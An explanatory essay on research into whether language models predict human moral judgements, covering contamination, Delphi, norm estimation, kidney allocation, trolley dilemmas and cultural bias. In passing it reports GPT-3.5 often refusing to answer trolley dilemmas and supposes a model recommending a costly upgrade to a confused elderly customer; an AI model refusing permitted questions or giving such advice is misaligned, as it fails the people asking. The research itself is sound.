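In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small language models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the answers and learned no mathematics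 from them. The drop would probably be smaller in a moral test, because a model that cannot reproduce the exact answer can still guess that whipping a pony is wrong.

Deleting exact copies of a test from the training data doesn't remove all contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions, which can come from blog posts or teaching materials, also count as contamination. This is a particular problem in moral psychology because its best-known dilemmas are so widely discussed. The 464 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used came from five published papers. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) observes that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a test is clean either. A vignette published last week may retell an old story with new names.

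So researchers have to write new vignettes and collect people's judgements of them. This also lets them control how easy the morally relevant facts are to find. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes experiments in *Discerning What Matters* that did this. On published vignettes, language models generally outperformed people who were not experts in ethics. On new ones that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. But the new vignettes were both unfamiliar and harder to pick the relevant facts out of, so the reversal does not show how much contamination had helped the models on the published ones.

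Minimal pairs, which differ in one small detail, can isolate the effect of that detail. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, rewrote 30 of Dillion's scenarios so that the words hardly changed but the meaning did. They argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. In one scenario, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's mean rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The model apparently responded to the familiar sentence, though it may also have processed "shave" as a typing error. Changing whose beard it was, or why the man wanted it off, would produce a more natural pair.

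A set of pairs should include both changes that ought to alter the verdict and changes that ought not to, because a model that never changed its verdict would pass every test of the second kind. Libert and colleagues test for both without using human ratings. In one of their scenarios, a support agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises in five steps from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The model's verdict may switch at some price, but it should not switch back as the price rises further, and rewording the scenario should not change it. Across their scenarios, rewording alone moved the rate of one verdict by up to 99 percentage points. Passing these tests would show only that a model is consistent, since a model that recommended the upgrade at every price would also pass, despite giving harmful advice.

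### What would count against each view?

If correct verdicts require lived experience, models should keep misjudging experiences that are hard to describe, even after developers fix their other faults. Many of the faults researchers have found so far are irrelevant to this prediction. A person can see that "Case 1" and "(A)" are only labels without having lost a parent, so a model influenced by those labels must have some other problem.

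A fairer test would give new vignettes about, say, miscarriage to women who have had one, to people who have not, and to models. It would count against the view that lived experience is necessary if the models' verdicts, and how they changed between versions of a vignette, were closer to those of the experienced women than the inexperienced people's were. One could object that experience can also distort judgement, as when people who had braved the icy water near Chicago looked down on Pat for giving up. Researchers could avoid this by using only verdicts that both groups still accept after discussing the case together.

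Sentimentalists might expect a model without disgust to be too permissive about taboo acts that harm nobody but that people strongly condemn, if predicting this condemnation requires disgust. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on such acts. Matching people's condemnation of unfamiliar taboos would refute the sentimentalist prediction but, like other correct verdicts, would not count against Véliz's argument.

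If models track a cultural average, the errors we should expect depend on whether that average is the mean or the majority view. A model that tracked the mean would have hardly any absolute error, so a model whose ratings were all 1.3 times the human mean would count against that version. A model that tracked the majority would exaggerate moderate preferences. MINT Lab describes an experiment with dilemmas for self-driving cars in which GPT-4's preferences were almost absolute where people's were moderate, which fits the majority version better.

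Both versions would be wrong about a model that reproduced the full spread of opinion on disputed cases, and about one that departed from the average verdict for a good reason. To test for the second kind of model, a researcher could hide a detail in a vignette that most readers miss but nearly everyone considers decisive once somebody points it out. For example, a man refuses to lend his sister his car, and most readers call him mean because they overlooked an earlier remark that she has started drinking again. A model that called his refusal reasonable at the first attempt would differ from the average verdict but match the one people reach on reflection.

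If text is enough for predicting moral judgements, models should match people's verdicts on both old and new vignettes, and their verdicts should shift as people's do when the details change. Two groups of people who rate the same acts will give different mean ratings, so models need only come as close to people as one human group comes to another. A larger gap would be evidence against the view that text is enough if it persisted through several generations of models and closed only when developers added something besides text, such as recordings of family life.

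A few failures would not be enough to show that a system has not captured moral judgement. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by van Rooij and others that no computer model trained on observations can feasibly match people on every possible input. If the argument is sound, every such model will fail on some inputs, and those failures may have nothing to do with the lack of a human life.

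Evidence against the view that experience matters only for understanding or authority is harder to find, because its defenders expect models to give good verdicts. Systematic mistakes about experiences such as grief would be evidence against it, since they would suggest that experience matters for verdicts too. If experience matters for understanding, models and people should give different reasons even when their verdicts agree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon, 2026) reports such a difference across 500 moral cases, although models may give unusual reasons because of how companies trained them.

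A model would count against the claim about understanding only if it could explain its verdicts, apply those explanations to unfamiliar kinds of case and notice what a vignette leaves out, all as well as people with the relevant experience. Anyone who still denied that it understood would have to say what else understanding involves. If the answer is a feeling, no test of the model's answers can settle the matter. Such tests have even less bearing on the claim about authority, because it concerns standing rather than accuracy.

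### Predicting how an event will change people

A more demanding test would ask models to predict how people's judgements change after an experience such as becoming a parent. Researchers could ask several hundred people to judge a set of new vignettes about family duties, and ask them again two years later, when some had become parents. Those who had not would serve as a comparison, because opinions also drift for other reasons. Suppose the share who think a father may miss his brother's wedding to stay with a sick baby rises from 40 to 60 per cent among the new parents and from 40 to 45 per cent among the others. The change to predict would be 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. Researchers would give only the first round of answers to the model and to two groups of human forecasters, one of parents and one of people without children.

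Paul's account of transformative experience gives some reason to expect the childless forecasters to do badly and the model to do no better. If the model did as well as the parents, the written record would contain at least some of what parenthood teaches people about family duties. That would be strong evidence against the view that correct verdicts require experience, but weaker evidence about understanding, since someone can predict a change without seeing why it is right.

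A speed-dating experiment suggests how much other people's reports can help. Beforehand, some students saw a profile of their date, and others read another student's account of the experience. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports that those who read the account predicted more accurately how their own dates would go, although participants had expected the profile to be more useful. But the students presumably already knew what it is like to meet a stranger and hope to be liked, and they were predicting their own experience, not a change in their moral views.

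The test would have to use events whose effects psychologists have not already published. Otherwise a model might only be repeating a known result, such as the one from the polar plunge.

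## How closely do models' verdicts match people's?

How well a model predicts people's verdicts depends heavily on the kind of case. In one experiment, several models came closer to the average American view of everyday manners than nearly all the American participants did. But models from the same period often disagreed with most people about which patient should get a kidney.

### Delphi and its critics

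In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, which gave a short moral verdict on whatever a user typed in. It called "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They started from a language model with extra training on common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it is all right to tell a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen. They then trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by American crowd workers, most of them white and educated.

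Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on some of these judgements, which they had kept out of its training. Its verdicts matched 92.8 per cent of them, against 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements. But the comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on other judgements from the same collection in the same format. When the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8 per cent. A few examples can't teach a model much about right and wrong, so GPT-3 had probably lost many of its points because the prompt hadn't shown what sort of answer the test required.

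Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. Jiang and colleagues paired 213 groups of people with rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of about 8,000 statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is, in which case the test did not measure only its moral views.

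In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the whole project, not just to Delphi's mistakes. They pointed out that Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. For instance, Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. The situations are also short fragments with almost no context, and people sometimes decide differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. Even a perfect score would show only that Delphi answered as these crowd workers would have at the time.

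Talat and colleagues mainly object that accurately predicting average opinion is no substitute for ethics. They deny that morality is like the weight of an ox, which anyone can check and which the average guess of visitors to a fair can closely match. They mention past views about slavery as an example of how wrong accepted opinion can be. They argue that societies correct such errors through debate, and that a machine that hands out verdicts cuts the debate short. Nobody is accountable for those verdicts either, since they don't belong to any particular person.

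Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to describe people's judgements, which they do not necessarily endorse. Talat and colleagues argue that this is no defence, because telling a user that something is wrong is prescriptive whatever the designers intended. They seem right about a public website that answers moral questions. But their objection is to using predictions as verdicts, and it would apply even if Delphi had matched the crowd workers every time, so it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot predict what people will say.

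### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

Researchers soon found that a general-purpose model could predict moral ratings without training on a specialised dataset like Norm Bank. *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, by Dillion and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. The result attracted attention partly because experiments on people are slow and expensive. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, asked in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether psychologists need to question people at all if GPT gives the answers people would give.

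According to *how are those ai participants doing anyway*, an online review of such experiments, each GPT-3.5 prompt included four example scenarios, which the researchers drew at random from 16 that were not part of the test. Such examples can show a model how people use a rating scale, but they reveal little about the 464 other scenarios. Schröder and colleagues add that the correlation was about equally strong across age groups and for men and women.

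Models' moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors, as the experiment from Ohio State University shows. Matthew Grizzard and his co-authors compared the ratings of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. For example, they would probably judge someone who forgot her mother's birthday more harshly than most of her friends would. They also used little of the rating scale.

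A close match with people in one experiment is also weak evidence of a close match in the next. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments about moral and legal judgement with four models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others.

### Can a model predict good manners?

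Models have done especially well on everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as being in a church or one's own room, to produce 555 scenarios. The 555 American participants (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

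The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. They put each scenario to each model five times and averaged the answers. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The researchers also calculated how far each model and each participant typically was from the average rating. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants.

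People could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage. If the average rating is 4.5, nobody who has to choose a whole number can get closer than half a point. Strimling and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded. GPT-4.5 then came closer than 553 of the 555 people, and later models also did well:

| Model | Typical error (points) | Typical error, rounded | People it beat | People it beat, rounded |
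|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates correlated better with people's ratings than those of the older GPT-4.5, so it was better at telling which behaviours people find more appropriate than others. But its estimates were further from people's ratings on average.

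The models estimated an average, while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which is the most important one and remains after rounding.

Beating people at predicting the average rating is easier than it sounds, because they were giving their own opinions rather than trying to guess the average. The spread of their ratings gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32, which is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number. With 40 to 50 ratings per scenario, the standard deviation was therefore a little over 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person's honest opinion would be between 1.5 and 2 points from the average. A model with an error of 0.68 has still learned a great deal.

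Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they are reporting what they think the shared norm is more than their own preference. This is plausible for belching in church, but less so when people know that others disagree with them and keep their own view anyway, as they often do on moral questions.

### Where the models went wrong

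GPT-4.5's largest error was about waving to a friend in one's own room. It estimated 3.02, while people's average was 7.72. Its next largest was about reading in church, for which it estimated 2.73 and people's average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the model took "reading" to mean reading privately during a service, whereas people probably thought of hymns and prayers.

Lack of lived experience alone doesn't explain such mistakes, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also lack it and all came within 1.2 points of people's average on waving. On reading in church, GPT-5 was slightly too high, while Claude Sonnet 4 was still about 4 points too low. Mistakes like these are partly due to ambiguous wording. For example, "read in class" could mean reading the textbook or reading a novel under the desk. On that item, GPT-5 was almost exactly right and Claude Sonnet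 4 was nearly 6 points too low.

Some errors persisted in all four models, which overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the cinema by between 1.5 and 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films contain many such kisses but seldom mention how annoying they are for other people in the audience. If so, the problem resembles the one blind people have in learning the colour of crows, which sighted people rarely mention. More written complaints about kissing at the cinema would then help the models, even though they have never been to one.

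All four models also underestimated the appropriateness of mumbling at the cinema, by 2 to 3 points. Mumbling is usually a fault, but during a film it may be the most considerate way to say something. The researchers think the models applied the general rule and missed the exception. That may be right, though people's average rating of 4.00 suggests that they weren't enthusiastic about mumbling there either.

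### When people estimate the average too

In a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compared six models with 320 people at estimating Americans' average ratings of the 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the earlier result was not simply due to people giving their own opinions. However, beating the average person is a weaker result than beating nearly everybody.

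Many participants gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, though they were asked to estimate an average. This suggests that some of them knew the norms better than they could express them in numbers. A man who has taken the bus to work for thirty years may behave perfectly on it and still be bad at guessing whether other passengers would rate humming at 3 or 5. The experiment measured how well people could estimate average ratings, which matters less in daily life than following the norms.

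Averaging several models' estimates hardly improved them, because the models made similar errors. Averaging people's estimates improved them dramatically, because one person's errors differed from another's and largely cancelled out. Statistics explains the difference. If every estimator's errors have variance σ² and any two estimators' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of

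σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The errors of the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested had pairwise correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of about 0.5. Averaging the estimates of four such models leaves 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5 per cent of a single model's error variance, and adding more similar models could not bring it below 50 per cent. Averaging the estimates of 20 people whose errors were unrelated would leave only 5 per cent of a single person's error variance.

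The most accurate estimates in the follow-up came from combining people's estimates with models'. This doesn't show that people contributed something the models lacked, though they may have drawn on what they had learned by living in America. Averaging estimates with different errors can improve accuracy even when the people know nothing the models don't.

### Who should get the kidney?

Models match people less well when a decision requires weighing one consideration against another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney. They compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier experiments. According to a Penn State University summary, also titled *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), these people had no specified medical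 training.

When two patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed with people less when the patients differed only in the number of dependent family members. Most people favoured the patient with more, as did GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

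In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight patients in every pairing. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People and models agreed on the top two patients and the bottom two. Among the other four, people tended to put age first, but might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

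Groff and Symons expect this kind of rigidity from machine learning when values conflict. But two of the Gemini models ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did, so not every language model has this fault.

Dickerson and colleagues also used cases that an earlier team had designed to be either easy or controversial. The models matched people on the easy cases, where more than 90 per cent of people usually agreed. On several of the controversial ones, most models preferred the patient most people had rejected. For example, people were willing to count having children in favour of a patient with a record of serious crimes, but the models often did not. The models also gave more weight than people did to how many years a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had been waiting. Russo and colleagues similarly found that models matched people better on clear cases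 than on disputed ones in dilemmas from Reddit.

The models also hardly ever chose to flip a coin, which people did much more often. Hosseini suggests in the Penn State summary that people may express indecision because they don't want to be responsible for the choice. If he is right, this is one of the few results here that might be related to having lived a human life, since someone who can imagine losing sleep over a decision has a reason to leave it to a coin, and a model presumably does not.

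Extra training on people's choices removed part of the difference. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58 per cent of the decisions before this training and 77 per cent afterwards. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases through a series of questions, reached 78 per cent from the same data. The tree had no background knowledge of families or kidneys, so disagreement among people probably limited both. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had not.

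### Trolley problems

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 dilemmas, most of them versions of the trolley problem. On average, people chose to sacrifice the smaller number in 52 per cent of cases, and the models did so in 64 per cent. These averages understate the difference, because the models made that choice about as often as people did in only a few of the dilemmas.

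But the human figures are not very reliable. Some come from academic experiments, but others come from a website of deliberately absurd trolley problems, where visitors may well choose whatever they find funniest. The researchers also counted a model's refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene. GPT-3.5 often refused, so its results partly reflect its reluctance to answer.

Differences in how companies trained their models are a better explanation than a lack of horror for why models sacrifice people more readily. A sentimentalist might suspect that models do so because they feel no horror at pushing a man off a bridge, since the research on psychopathy showed that people with little empathy are also slightly more willing to push him. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a later version of the experiment, which reports results for four models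 from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number. None of these models has lived a human life, and there is no obvious reason to think one feels more horror than another.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) describes language models as overconfident and says that their decisive answers amplify cognitive biases. This could happen if a model always gives the majority's answer. If 60 per cent of people think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one, even where the difference ought not to matter, the model will make that mistake every time.

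### What is reasonable?

Courts often have to decide whether somebody acted reasonably, for instance whether a shop took too long to clean up a spill. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people to judge amounts in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half gave the amount they thought reasonable, and half the amount they thought ideal. The researchers also put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, 20 times each.

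The models' answers differed detectably from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, but most of the differences were moderate. Patel and colleagues are too generous to the models in concluding that the models broadly track people's judgements and that the typical answer was not wildly different on any question. People's median answer for how many days the government may hold an immigrant before deportation was 10, and the models' was 90. The models' answers were also twice as high as people's for the time allowed before a criminal trial (12 weeks instead of 6) and for how long employers may keep former staff from working for competitors (12 months instead of 6). For the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, the models' answer was 5 per cent and people's was 15 per cent.

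Patel and colleagues see a tendency to favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to detect one. Some of the models' answers may simply repeat legal rules that most of the participants didn't know. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, which is what the models almost always answered. Repeating the law would be a poor way to predict what ordinary people find reasonable, but it would not show that the models give less weight to immigrants' interests.

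*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Arbel repeated three experiments on how ordinary people think about negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 decisions simulated by models. Law textbooks teach that negligence depends mainly on whether a precaution was worth its cost, but people care more about whether someone did what others normally do. The models reproduced this preference and, like people, judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. So models can match people's judgements even when these differ from the textbook rule, which they could not do by only repeating legal rules.

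### Must one live among people to learn their norms?

The models estimated what Americans think of behaviour on buses better than most Americans did, although they had never been on a bus. Many psychologists have held that people learn norms through social experience, such as joining in, making mistakes and seeing others frown. The strongest version of this view is that nobody can learn norms any other way. The results on manners are good evidence against that version, at least if learning a norm means being able to predict what people will approve of.

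Strimling and colleagues go further and attribute the models' success to statistical learning from language alone. Their experiment does not establish that, because companies had adjusted all of these models in post-training, where human ratings can shape a model's answers. Someone who thinks that learning norms takes social feedback could say that the models received some, since a rater who marks down a rude answer corrects the model somewhat as a parent corrects a child. Researchers could test how much this feedback contributed by giving the same 555 scenarios to models that have only been pretrained.

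The models' failures don't support the claim about living among people either. So far, models have differed most from people on dilemmas that hardly anyone has faced, such as choosing between two kidney patients or deciding what to do about a runaway trolley. They have done best on judging eating, talking and laughing in ordinary places. If a model's main handicap were that it had never lived, we would expect something more like the reverse, because people draw most on daily life when they judge everyday behaviour. Models probably do better on everyday behaviour partly because people agree about it more, and a norm is easier to learn when nearly everyone who writes about it says the same thing.

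However, the experiment on manners covered only the United States and required only average ratings of short phrases. Crying was included, but a person can know that people don't expect tears at a job interview without understanding grief. It is harder to judge whether an interviewer who carries on with the questions wrongs an applicant whose father died that morning.

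## Do models settle on a cultural average, and whose average is it?

Models can estimate how the average American feels about belching in church. This doesn't confirm the complaint that they can offer only average opinion, because researchers asked them for an average. Someone who asks a model whether to lend her brother money wants a verdict, and that verdict need not match the model's estimate of what most people think.

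### Mirrors and market prices

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, argues in her book *The AI Mirror* that a language model reflects patterns in human writing as a mirror reflects light, and has no more of a mind than a reflection does. She told New Humanist that "mirroring statistically common patterns is all that these systems ever do", even when they answer correctly. In her example, researchers asked models how to take just a goat across a river. The models recommended several trips back and forth, as in the old puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across.

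Technology and Society's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which Vallor calls AI tools "mirrors pointing backwards" that reflect only the dominant patterns in our data. She argues that people who use them to look into the future restrict their moral imagination. Models do learn from past writing, but this is less damaging than it sounds because past writing includes dissent. Majorities have been badly wrong, for instance about slavery, and some people said so in writing at the time. Her objection therefore depends mostly on whether a model can draw on the unpopular arguments in its training text as well as the dominant ones.

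Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take a milder view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare language models with libraries, elections and markets, which all let people use what others know. The price of bread, for example, condenses information about harvests, wages and demand into one number, which a shopper can act on without knowing the details. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on the knowledge of thousands of earlier applicants.

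Farrell and colleagues write that large models reproduce the probabilities in their training text well "on average". This describes the models' accuracy rather than an average opinion. It implies that models will do best in situations that are common in the text and worst in rare or new ones, but a model could be perfectly accurate about a common question on which families disagree. Farrell and colleagues worry that models may make culture more uniform, but they also suggest that people could instead set models with different perspectives to debate one another.

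### One case and three kinds of answer

Suppose that a father reads his teenage daughter's messages because he thinks someone is bullying her, and that 60 people in 100 approve. A model could reflect this opinion in three ways:

- It could report the split, by saying that about 60 per cent of people would approve.
- It could reproduce the split, by approving in 60 of 100 separate conversations and disapproving in the other 40.
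- It could approve every time.

A correct report of the split shows that a model has accurate information about public opinion, but it doesn't include the model's own verdict. The same model could still approve every time when asked for one.

Chat models often choose the likelier option every time, even when told to vary their answers, according to Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose between two options, picking A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It picked A in all 200 separate attempts. When they swapped the percentages it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its choice. Yet when they asked it to describe the whole distribution in a single answer, it gave 70 and 30.

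Jang and colleagues found a similar difference with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They measured the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the public's distribution. That share was 46% when GPT-4o answered as each of 100 imaginary respondents, and 22% when they asked it how Americans had answered.

The same pattern appears with moral questions. Sauter and Schirmer found that most of their 22 models were decisive about each dilemma rather than evenly uncertain, and that larger models tended to be more decisive.

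A fixed verdict isn't obviously a fault, since a grandmother who approves of the father today will probably approve tomorrow too. It becomes a problem when many people consult the same model. If a million parents each asked a randomly chosen person about the father, about 400,000 would hear that he was wrong, but none would if they all asked a model that always approves.

### Real quarrels from Reddit

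Russo and colleagues compared people's and models' verdicts on real disputes. They collected 22,451 forum posts from the second half of 2024, including the one about the brother's tuition bill. To reduce the chance that models would remember the originals or side with the narrator, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual phrasing. They kept only the retellings that GPT-4o-mini did not recognise as forum posts in any of three checks. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 each. They then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

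The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best OpenAI models differed from people's by an average of 25 percentage points, and the share from Claude models by 28. The models matched people's verdicts well when more than 90 per cent of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the OpenAI models were off by about 34 points.

A model that always sided with the majority would also match people better on clear cases than on disputed ones. It would be off by 5 points if 95 per cent of people agreed, but by 40 if 60 per cent did. So the better match on clear cases doesn't show that models understand those cases better. The OpenAI models can't have given the same verdict every time on each disputed case, because they would then have been off by at least 40 points where the majority was 60 per cent or less. But tossing a coin for each answer would have brought them closer, to within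 about 10 points.

Combining the ten models' answers reduced the average gap only to 22 points. Asking several companies' models for advice is therefore not much like asking several friends. Having a model answer as people of various ages and genders also helped little.

Russo and colleagues then sorted 3,783 expressions of value in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds, such as honesty, loyalty to family or personal freedom. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the values in models' explanations and 5.5 per cent of those in people's. Models neglected values such as inclusivity, convenience and good communication.

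Some of this difference may be stylistic. A person's "it's his phone bill, let him sort it out" may express the same value as a chatbot's "respecting his autonomy", but only the chatbot uses the standard word. Models also give harm, respect and promise-keeping a different weight than people do, according to *Agreement Is Not Alignment*.

To widen the range, Russo and colleagues developed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

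1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across all the dilemmas.
2. Estimate how often they mention each value in dilemmas on a particular topic, using the overall counts as a starting point.
3. Draw a small set of values at random from that estimate, with more common values more likely to come up, and give each a weight.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma in light of those values, and repeat with a new set for every verdict.

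In the father's case, one set might contain trust, autonomy and honesty, and the next might contain protection, care and responsibility. The sets don't include people's verdicts, yet on the most disputed dilemmas, the gap between models and people fell from 31 percentage points to 5. The ten most common values' share of all the values that models mentioned fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent. The method also reduced the average gap from 24 points to 11 on 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values.

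The researchers also tried sets based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few broad kinds such as care and loyalty. These brought no improvement, so an arbitrary push was not enough to spread the answers out. The models apparently could work out what someone with particular concerns would conclude about a case, but they kept starting from the same few concerns when nobody gave them others. This is evidence against the idea that training leaves only the dominant patterns in a model.

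Most users see one answer rather than 32, so the researchers also combined several sets of values into a single reply. A hundred participants rated these replies as clearly more pluralistic than ordinary ones, but preferred them in only 51.6 per cent of comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always side with the majority. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' relationship advice with that of an online community, and finds that they differ most where people agree most. The study looked at 153 posts in which at least 70 per cent of the comments counted favoured leaving a partner, often because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety. Models were much more cautious. On the study's measure of advice to leave, the gap between models and people was 0.17 for posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving and 0.34 where at least 80 per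 cent did. The study compared models with the top comment on each post, which may be blunter than the typical one. Even so, if models merely repeated the majority's advice, the gap would not widen as the majority grew.

### Whose average?

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people.

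*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the survey asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and also tested models from Meta and Google. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

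These models were reporting public opinion, not giving their own verdicts, and they still got it wrong outside the West. They also exaggerated Americans' moral concern, so they were not simply attributing Western views to everyone. That might explain only the low estimates for Nigeria, if Nigerians express more moral concern than Americans do. The models seem to have learned something closer to a flattering picture of the West than to its average opinion.

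Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, points out that people also misjudge the moral values of other groups. American liberals and conservatives, for example, misread each other. The models' lack of a human life may therefore not explain these errors, since even fifty years of living in Ohio teaches a person very little about Morocco. Atari also suggests that models may estimate values more accurately for countries with greater press freedom, which would make sense if the main problem is what text is available. The survey has its own bias, because people answered online and may have been more educated or more connected to the wider world than their neighbours.

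Dolan reports that the models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations when the researchers asked in the local language, even though this might be expected to help by drawing on text by local people. The researchers tested this with new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini for its own judgements instead. They took questions from two international surveys about whether acts such as divorce or bribery can be justified, and put them to the model in the languages the surveys had used in each country. The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than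 people's answers did.

The pattern varied by topic. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, the model's answers clustered around the range typical of Western countries. On dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes, it was stricter than people in most countries, including Western ones, so it was not reproducing any group's average on those topics.

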